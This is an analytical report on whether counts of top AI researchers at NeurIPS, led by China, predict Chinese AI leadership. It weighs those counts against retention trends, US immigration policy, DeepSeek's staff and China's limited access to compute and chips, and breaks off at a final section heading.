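# Does China's growing share of top AI researchers predict Chinese AI leadership?

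## What the counts of top AI researchers measure and show

More than half of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading annual AI conference, earned their first degree in China. In a September 2026 count, more of them worked in China than in the United States, which still had a comfortable lead in 2022. Some analysts think these figures predict Chinese leadership in AI. Others reply that advanced chips matter more than people, and US export controls have limited China's access to those chips since 2022. Still others expect the country that puts AI to use fastest to gain the most.

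Part of the disagreement is about what "leadership" means. A country can lead in published research, by producing more of the papers or the more influential ones. It can lead in models, by having the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Or it can lead in use, by using AI in more of its firms, public services and regions. A country could be first in one of these and well behind in another. The talent counts sample people who publish papers, so they are most direct as evidence about published research. Using them to draw conclusions about models or use requires a further argument.

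Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who produced the 2026 count, call the contest over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent" in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* If that is right, a count of researchers comes close to a forecast of who will have the best models, so it matters a good deal whom Ma and Yang counted and how.

### How the tracker works

The method comes from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. After a trial run, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), MacroPolo published two editions of its Global AI Talent Tracker. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) covers the 2019 conference, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers the 2022 conference. Ma and Yang then continued the series at Carnegie China with authors from the 2025 conference.

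Each edition starts from people with a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The conference accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. MacroPolo infers from these rates that the authors are roughly the top 20% of the field, and calls them "top-tier". The label is loose because an acceptance rate describes submitted papers rather than researchers, and strong researchers who submit nothing are not ranked.

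The next step is to assign each author an origin based on the country of their undergraduate degree. A "Chinese-origin" researcher is anyone with a first degree from a university in China, regardless of citizenship. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Michigan counts as American. MacroPolo warned in 2019 that this method could slightly understate the Chinese share.

Finally, the counts record where each researcher currently works, but the rule for this has varied. The 2019 trial run used the location of the employer's headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. In the 2020 edition, MacroPolo used headquarters for one figure and the researcher's physical location for another.

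The first tracker's sample was 675 authors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which had updated that dataset to see where the same people had gone. For 2025, Ma and Yang used AI tools to process far more records, which gave them a sample of 10,280 researchers, about 40% of the year's authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

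| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022, first published | 2022, per Carnegie Endowment | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | – | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China (retention rate) | 34% | – | 57% | 69% |

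The two columns for 2022 should match but differ slightly. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from a Washington think tank that used MacroPolo's charts, gives 42% for the United States, and MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) gives 28% for China. Carnegie's figures for the same year are 46.4% and 27.1%, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The gap may arise because one column counts researchers by their employer's headquarters and the other by where they work, though this is a guess. Counting by headquarters would add staff at American companies' laboratories in Europe, Canada and Beijing to the US share. The American share falls after 2022 by 8 points from the 42% baseline and by 12 from Carnegie's, but China passes the United States on both.

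### What drove the change

A rough calculation (not Carnegie's) estimates how many of the researchers working in a country also took their first degree there. For China, it multiplies the share of authors who trained in the country by the share of those who work there, which gives 46% × 57% = 26% for 2022 and 57% × 69% = 39% for 2025. Both results are about a percentage point below the actual share of authors who work in China, so nearly everyone who does this kind of research in China also took a first degree there. The same calculation for the United States, which retains 89% of the authors it trained, gives under 12% of all authors, or about a third of those who work in the country.

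If retention had stayed at 57%, the larger supply of Chinese-trained authors would have raised the product of supply and retention from 26% to about 32%. Better retention would have had about the same effect with supply still at 46%. Each factor explains roughly half of the rise, and a small remainder comes from the two growing together.

The distinction between supply and retention matters for a forecast because they change at different speeds. Supply reflects decisions that Chinese universities made years ago. Ruihan Huang, one of the tracker's lead authors, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that China had about 2,000 AI majors, and an expansion of that size keeps producing graduates for a long time. Retention depends on jobs, pay and visas, and could rise or fall more quickly.

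Carnegie also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729, even though China had taken the lead. These figures appear to compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, over whole careers, rather than count one year's arrivals and departures. Of the 10,280 researchers, 57% (about 5,860) took their first degree in China and 40.6% (about 4,170) work there, so China still trains many more of these researchers than it employs. The difference is about 1,700, close to the published loss.

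A falling American share also doesn't imply a shrinking American workforce, because the conference has roughly doubled in size. Carnegie counts 5,823 accepted papers for 2025 and MacroPolo counts 2,671 for 2022, which implies growth of 118%, but the two totals probably don't cover the same parts of the programme. The conference's own fact sheet, NeurIPS (2022), lists 2,905 papers for 2022, and the business news site KrASIA reports 5,290 for 2025. Comparing the two larger totals, or the two smaller ones, gives growth of about 100%.

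On that basis, if the number of authors per paper stayed constant, the American contingent grew by nearly half between 2022 and 2025 while its share fell from 46% to 34%. China's contingent tripled over the same period. (With the mismatched totals, the American contingent would have grown by about 60% and China's would have somewhat more than tripled.) These are also rough calculations, not published figures, but it is fairly safe to say that the United States had more of these researchers in 2025 than in 2022 and that China added them much faster.

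### The top 2%

MacroPolo also looked at a much smaller "most elite" group (about the top 2%), where the United States was stronger. By ITIF's account, 65% of this group worked in the United States in 2019 and 57% in 2022. China's share rose 4 points from below 8%, so it was still under 12%. Where these researchers earned their first degrees changed faster than where they worked. The share with American first degrees fell from 35% to 28%, and the share with Chinese first degrees rose from 10% to 26%.

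MacroPolo's count began with a 2019 trial run, which covered all 113 researchers whose papers NeurIPS had selected for oral presentation in 2018. Only ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one.

The top 2% in 2022 closely resembled the top 20% in 2019. In both groups, just over a quarter had trained in China, just under three-fifths worked in the United States, and about a tenth worked in China. The elite group may follow the broader one with a lag of about three years, but two observations of a small group are weak evidence for this, and the lag could have shortened since. If the lag held, the top 2% of 2025 would still have worked mostly outside China, with the United States well ahead. The figures for this group matter more than the headline figures if a few exceptional people produce most of the breakthroughs.

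### Where the numbers can mislead

The 10,280 researchers in the 2025 count don't appear to be a random sample. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the data came from OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang followed the people whose records ran from first degree to current employer. If authors in China are more likely to fill in a complete record than authors in the United States, the count will overstate China's share. A difference of about a fifth would be enough to erase China's lead.

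Other counts make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. *The Economist* analysed the 2025 authors separately and found that 51% had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The same analysis found that about 37% of the researchers worked in China, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. These figures are 6 and 4 points lower than Carnegie's, which may reflect the choice of sample. AI World, which examined all the accepted papers, also found that China was the largest contributor. Chinese-trained researchers are clearly the largest group, but the exact margin by workplace is less certain.

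A larger complication is that the tracker's first edition counted current graduate students, so a doctoral student at Tsinghua could count as "working in China". City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. If those proportions held for the NeurIPS authors of 2025, which nobody has shown, researchers in China who had finished their studies would make up about 21% of all authors and those in the United States about 24%, so China would no longer lead. But today's doctoral students will be the senior researchers of the 2030s, so a forecast that left them out would understate China's future strength.

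The counts also depend on who publishes. Chinese academic careers have long depended heavily on papers in prestigious venues such as NeurIPS, while the leading American AI companies now keep much of their best work unpublished. A researcher who leaves a university for one of these companies and stops publishing drops out of the sample, although that person may now be closer to the frontier. Google was the top institution in Carnegie's ranking for 2022, and Peking University and Tsinghua came first and second in 2025. Either more Chinese research or less publishing at Google would produce that change, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the ranking.

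Some evidence suggests that the people who build frontier models are a different group from the people who publish. According to ITIF, 38% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China. *The Economist* found that only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, according to Ifeng (凤凰网). The Ifeng article also mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. These shares differ so much that a conference sample is a poor guide to the staff of any particular laboratory.

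The counts also cover only one conference, NeurIPS. MacroPolo acknowledged this in 2019 and wanted to add citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests. Ma and Yang keep using NeurIPS so that the years are comparable, but they are comparable only while researchers in every country keep submitting to it as before.

That condition may already have failed. In March 2026 a dispute at NeurIPS over US sanctions led to a Chinese boycott of the conference. If a quarter of China-based authors had stayed away in 2025, and authors elsewhere had filled their places in proportion, China's share would have dropped from 41% to just over 30% and the American share would have risen from 34% to about 40%. The United States would have regained the lead even though no researcher had changed jobs. Carnegie published its count of the December 2025 conference the following September, so a comparable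 count for 2026 is unlikely before well into 2027. A drop in China's share would be hard to interpret, but a further rise despite the boycott would be strong evidence of real growth.

### Other ways of counting

Several broader measures also put China ahead, sometimes by much more. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to Ifeng (凤凰网). This count covers anyone active in AI research, without the quality filter that a selective conference applies. If half of the Chinese researchers and 30% of the American ones are still students, excluding them lowers the ratio from about 3.6 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a wide gap.

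China leads in publications and patents in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on the field, Fortune (2026) reports. The same edition describes the United States as home to the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". This contradicts Digital Science unless the two count different people, which they probably do, since "developers" includes people who write software and may never have written a paper.

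The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker is meant to measure research quality rather than volume. It ranks countries in each technology by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers, and China comes first in most fields. This is better evidence of a lead in published research than a count of papers, because other researchers have to find the work useful enough to cite. But researchers tend to cite people they know, so a country with many researchers generates many citations to its own work.

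Any of these measures could miss a lag in models. Only public work gets cited, so a company that keeps its training methods secret earns no citations for them. The papers also cover many fields. AI World found that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the dominant field at NeurIPS, and a country could do very well in robotics research without having the best language model. Training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power, which counts of papers and people don't measure. Once a paper is out, laboratories everywhere can use what is in it.

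Kaiming He's career shows how much the measures can differ. He studied at Tsinghua and then joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he and his co-authors wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a technique for training neural networks with very many layers. It is the most-cited paper of the century by *Nature*'s tally, and Ifeng (凤凰网) notes that nearly all generative AI, including ChatGPT and Gemini, uses its central idea. The paper counts as Chinese research by its authors' location but as American by their employer's headquarters. American companies made the best-known products that draw on it. He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a second post at Google DeepMind, so a count by workplace today would place him in the United States.

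## Whether Chinese researchers stay in the United States, and what policy changes

The United States can lose Chinese researchers when those already working there leave, or when those who would once have come stay home. These losses need different evidence and respond to different policies, though discussions of a "reverse brain drain" tend to conflate them. So far, departures of AI researchers look fairly modest, and most of the change seems to come from people who never went to the United States.

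### Those already in the country

The usual measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates of US doctoral programmes who remain in the country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced the careers of 2,000 recent AI graduates for *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019). More than 80% of the international PhDs stayed for at least five years, and CSET put the figure for Chinese PhDs at 91%. Fewer than a fifth of the international PhDs who left the country went to China.

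*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) found much the same across science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). More than 55,000 Chinese nationals earned US doctorates in these fields between 2000 and 2015, and about 90% still lived in the United States in February 2017. Most who left did so right after graduating.

These graduates finished before relations between the two countries had worsened much. In more recent data from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, 83% of the Chinese nationals who earned doctorates in 2017–19 were living in the United States in 2023. That appears to be a real but small decline. However, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that overall leave rates have been stable for decades, and that 20–30% of PhDs in AI-related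 subjects leave within 15 years. Its rates are based on scientists' publications and include Americans who move abroad, so they aren't directly comparable with the survey figures.

MacroPolo's talent tracker shows a similar pattern for top-tier researchers. In its 2019 sample, 88% of the Chinese-origin researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed to work there, and 10% went back to China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the sample's 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. Of those who remained, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

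This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it covers only 100 people, all of whom had chosen an American institution by 2019. It can't show what newer graduates do.

The ten who went to China also had a lot of influence for such a small group. Two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Yang was lead author of several widely cited papers. Yang returned to China in 2023 and started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

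Among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025, according to *China is winning the AI talent race* (*The Economist*, 2026). This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, though it seems to point the other way, because they followed one group of people over time and *The Economist* compared two different groups. The 2025 authors include many recent graduates who had better options in China than their predecessors did. The count excludes people who stopped publishing when they joined American companies, so the 28% probably overstates the return rate somewhat.

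It is also unclear how much the United States loses when a scientist leaves. Shvadron and colleagues used patent citations to measure who uses emigrants' research. American patent owners account for about 70% of the citations to work that these scientists published before leaving and about 50% of the citations to work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rises from 2% to 10%. By this measure, American firms still benefit more from an emigrant's later work than firms in the new country do, but patent citations capture little of the effect of a returnee who founds a rival company.

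### Those who never come

China's share of AI researchers can rise without anyone leaving the United States, if fewer Chinese researchers move there. The field is growing so fast that newcomers can quickly outnumber an established group, so China's share rises if most new Chinese-trained researchers take their first jobs in China.

By a rough estimate from The Economist's figures, most of the rise in retention, from roughly a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025, comes from people who did their graduate work in China. About three-fifths of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees seem to have stayed in China for graduate study. If the other two-fifths went abroad and 28% of them came back, returnees account for about 11 points of the 68%. Had the return rate stayed at 12%, retention would still have reached about 62%.

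The Carnegie Endowment gives the "balance of talent flows" between the two countries as 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. This means that for every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States. Despite its name, the ratio doesn't measure yearly migration. It counts people by where they are now, and some of the 30 may have arrived decades ago.

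The smaller group in the ratio is also tiny. If about 35% of the US-based researchers in Carnegie's sample are of Chinese origin, they number around 1,200, and the other group has only about 40 people. If it had 26, the ratio would still be 46 to 1. Some of the 40 may well be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home, since the tracker would count them as American. The ratio therefore shows that the United States still has many Chinese-trained researchers, but its fall since 2022 is very weak evidence of a trend.

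Chinese researchers are also still coming to the United States. Carnegie reports that the Chinese-origin share of researchers working there rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the total number of researchers working in the United States grew by nearly half over that period, so the number of Chinese origin must have grown by more than half. The United States is attracting a smaller share of Chinese researchers, but there are many more of them.

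### What pushed them and what pulled them

Carnegie suggests that more researchers remain in China because jobs there are easier to find and US visas are harder to get. Many American academics would also point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended in February 2022. In practice, prosecutors often pursued university scientists for failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academics under investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. The best-known was Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whose research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

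Xie and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2023) used the affiliations on scientific papers to find scientists with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later moved abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI, reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% increase after the China Initiative began. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, which implies about 430 moves there in 2010 and about 1,750 in 2021.

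But the trend was already rising before 2018, and the study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the Initiative's effect from that of the pandemic or better jobs in China. The team also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics, of whom 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues warn that people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Those who had thought about leaving also may not leave. The data include AI researchers only within a broad category for engineering and computer science.

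Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design to study a narrower question in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They studied the effect of investigations begun in 2018 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2018. Afterwards, the number of biomedical papers the first group published fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

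The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was widest in fields that depended most on NIH money and Chinese collaborators. Chinese lockdowns might still explain part of the later decline, since they would have affected the first group more. The study includes few if any AI researchers. Its main result concerns output, and its evidence on emigration is only suggestive.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most useful study of arrivals. It uses online CVs from about 129,000 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019 to compare ethnically Chinese students with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to worsen. The Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Together, these declines mean about 18% fewer ended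 up in the American workforce, mostly because fewer started US doctorates.

The pandemic can't explain the decline, because the data stop in 2019. Better jobs in China can't fully explain it, because many of the students went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying home. The decline also began two years before the China Initiative and was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility contributed more than any particular rule. But their study covers all of STEM, and China's AI industry has grown enormously since 2019. No study yet separates the effects of conditions in the United States from those of opportunities in China for the AI researchers who made their choices between 2022 and 2025.

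Interviews suggest that China's pull on researchers has become stronger. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that this was no longer true in 2025. Returnees who spoke to The Economist complained of long hours at Chinese firms, and some still thought the American research environment was better, but they had gone back for the job market, interesting work and family. A friendlier American visa policy would have little effect on those reasons.

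### What US immigration policy has done

In mid-2020, a presidential proclamation imposed the first large restriction, barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. The order exempted undergraduates, so it restricted new arrivals at the stage when most Chinese AI researchers used to come to the United States. Carnegie still cites it in 2026 as a reason fewer now come.

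In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, recommended giving green cards, which confer permanent residence, to everyone who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university. The obstacle is a rule that caps each country's nationals at 7% of the green cards issued in a year. Corrigan and colleagues cite a projection that a Chinese applicant in 2020 would wait more than a decade. The House of Representatives voted in February 2022 to exempt STEM PhDs from the cap, but the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August, left the exemption out.

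Policy tightened again in 2025. In May the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", and embassies stopped booking student-visa interviews for several weeks. By August President Donald Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, well above the 2019 peak of 372,000 (Simon 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*). Students choosing a doctoral programme that year could hardly have known what rules they would face on graduation. According to *The Economist*, Purdue also withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

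That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Later guidance exempted most graduates who switched from a student visa within the country, so the fee applied mainly to people hired from abroad. Meta could afford it for a researcher it badly wanted, but university departments and young start-ups often could not. CSET had already found that immigration obstacles kept foreign graduates away from small companies.

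In June 2026, a federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court then refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). Trump still extended the order in September for another year (Jacob, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a $103,265 fee through ordinary rule-making, with comments due by September 24 (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

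In late September 2026 the order had not been revoked, but the courts were blocking the payment and a replacement was coming. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, reports that the administration had introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

### If all of them left

In 2020 MacroPolo calculated what would happen if the United States expelled every researcher of Chinese origin and all of them went to China. The United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by about two-thirds. The table repeats the calculation for 2025, using Carnegie's workplace shares and *The Economist*'s estimate that about 35% of US-based authors earned their first degree in China. The result is illustrative, since it combines two samples and nobody expects such an expulsion.

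| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2019, if all left | 2025 | 2025, if all left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 34% | 22% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% | 53% |
| Gap | US ahead by 48 points | US ahead by 14 | China ahead by 7 points | China ahead by 31 |

If every Chinese researcher in the United States had returned to China in 2019, the United States would still have had more top AI researchers than China. In 2025, the same exodus would leave China with well over twice as many as the United States. The United States would lose 35% of its workforce, a larger loss than in 2019, while China's pool would grow by about 30%, when in 2019 it would have more than doubled. The United States now needs to keep these researchers more than China needs them to return.

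A more realistic assumption is that Chinese-origin researchers would leave at the slower pace Sheehan and Zhuang found, 10% over six years. The gap would then widen by only 2 to 3 points over that time, compared with the 26 points it moved in China's favour between 2022 and 2025.

### Security and openness in the laboratories

American companies rely heavily on the people these policies affect. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reports that all 11 new researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Of the 483 people listed as contributors to GPT-5, 15% had a Chinese degree, but the list included marketing and design staff, so the share among the researchers could be higher.

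Supporters of tighter vetting can point to real thefts. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. A laboratory's most valuable knowledge may fit in a few documents, and many employees need access to it, so one such theft could do more damage than years of ordinary departures. Metz and Tan also mention a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology in early 2023, but vetting employees does little to stop outside hackers.

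Sheehan argues that the benefits of employing Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. Helen Toner of CSET told Metz and Tan that companies see a crackdown on Chinese talent as "a real threat" to their edge in AI. Neither shows that the risk is small, and nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can measure it well. In Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022), Jack Corrigan takes a middle position, treating research security as a genuine concern but focusing on specific ties. Vetting for such ties could catch cases like Ding's undisclosed work for Chinese firms without treating birthplace as evidence.

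Narrow measures may also affect people they don't target. Flynn and colleagues found effects among ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and among probable Chinese-Americans, even though no visa rule applied to them. Jia and colleagues found that scientists at universities with publicly known investigations fared no differently from scientists elsewhere. Company statements can have a similar effect. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic in 2025 partly because its executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat. Yao went to Google, so the United States did not lose a researcher in that case.

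## Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

Researchers who stay in China can help it lead in models only if they have the resources to build them. The best evidence that they can do so with little computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips, is DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests in January 2025. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 took, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess.

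### Who built DeepSeek's models

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls are necessary but can't preserve the American lead on their own, because China now trains such people at home. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors across seven papers and finds a similar share, with 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) having spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

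Among DeepSeek's core researchers, the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten belong to this home-only group. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. DeepSeek seems to have relied on returnees more than the headline figure suggests.

The data are also rough. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications, and record affiliations rather than degrees, so someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there would count as home-only. If the catalogue merges people who share a name, it may also count some home-only authors as having foreign ties. The 2025 study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and a pharmaceutical company, which seem unlikely employers for them. A merged profile would combine several people's employers and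 citations, which could explain part of the link between American ties and high citation counts. The data also include people who weren't researchers. Of the 197 authors on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

Data on DeepSeek alone can't show how often talent produces strong models, because Zegart and Johnston chose the company for its success. Measuring that would require a comparison with Chinese laboratories that had similar staff but did worse. DeepSeek also had more chips than its reputation suggests. The famous $6 million figure covered only V3's final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite estimates of about half a billion dollars for the full cost. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the full cost nearer $1.6 billion and says that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before the export controls took effect.

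### What a shortage does to research

AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A change that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and researchers usually find out by training a larger model. Researchers with few chips therefore test fewer ideas, and test them on smaller models, where the results are less informative. Their company must also make its final training run smaller and serve users with whatever chips remain.

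A popular Chinese model can leave its developers with less compute for research, because serving users also takes compute. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that meeting daily demand took up most of what Chinese companies had, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

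*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Carnegie Endowment found that 34% of top-tier researchers work in the United States and 41% in China. By these figures, the United States has about nine times as much compute per researcher as China. This ratio is only a rough guide, since many of these researchers are at universities with little access to company chips, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

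### What skill can buy back

Skilled researchers can get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each word. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. DeepSeek's researchers found a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so the same memory can hold longer conversations or serve more people. Another of their methods reduced the computing needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It scores a model's answers to a question against one another, so researchers don't have to train a second model to judge them.

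In April 2026, Epoch AI analysed whether such gains could offset a tenfold shortage of compute. A gap of that size is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch considers three ways to close the gap and is sceptical of the first two.

Richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent, which makes it harder for a laboratory with fewer chips to compensate by inventing better methods faster. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI came up with most of the largest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models.

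A Chinese laboratory could copy its rivals' methods, as AI companies often do. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1's release. However, American companies can copy Chinese methods too, especially when DeepSeek publishes them. Copying also takes time, because even a laboratory that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it.

Epoch finds more promise in distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62% to R1's 72%, and much smaller models did far worse. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

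Distillation matters for the talent forecast because it probably depends less on the number of researchers than inventing new methods does. It also requires access to a stronger model, so it is a better way to follow the leader than to overtake it. American companies can make distillation harder by restricting who uses their best models.

### How scarce the chips are

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, the American market leader. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the computing power of Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

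China can also buy American chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. The table uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as the unit and counts each chip approved for sale as roughly one H100, which is close enough for a comparison.

| Source of compute | Approximate amount, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide output, 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 |
| US-approved sales to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 880,000, few delivered |
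| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a capable chip but not its best. The Commerce Department then approved sales of 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD in six months, which would have roughly doubled the supply that Huawei can provide in a year. But by July 2026 an official reported only "very few" shipments, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the hesitation came from China, where Beijing reportedly urged companies to hold off and buy domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August, most of each company's allowance still had to stay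 outside the mainland. Beijing therefore appears willing to accept part of the shortage to build a domestic chip industry.

Smuggling has mattered more so far. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

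A rule in force since November 19, 2026 targets several of these routes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres abroad now need a licence to provide significant compute from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese firms to have advanced chips made abroad through shell companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Congress may go further by the end of the year, with one bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It is too early to know how well the new rule works, but if it works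 well, the shortage in 2027 will be worse than the one DeepSeek worked under.

### Does compute decide?
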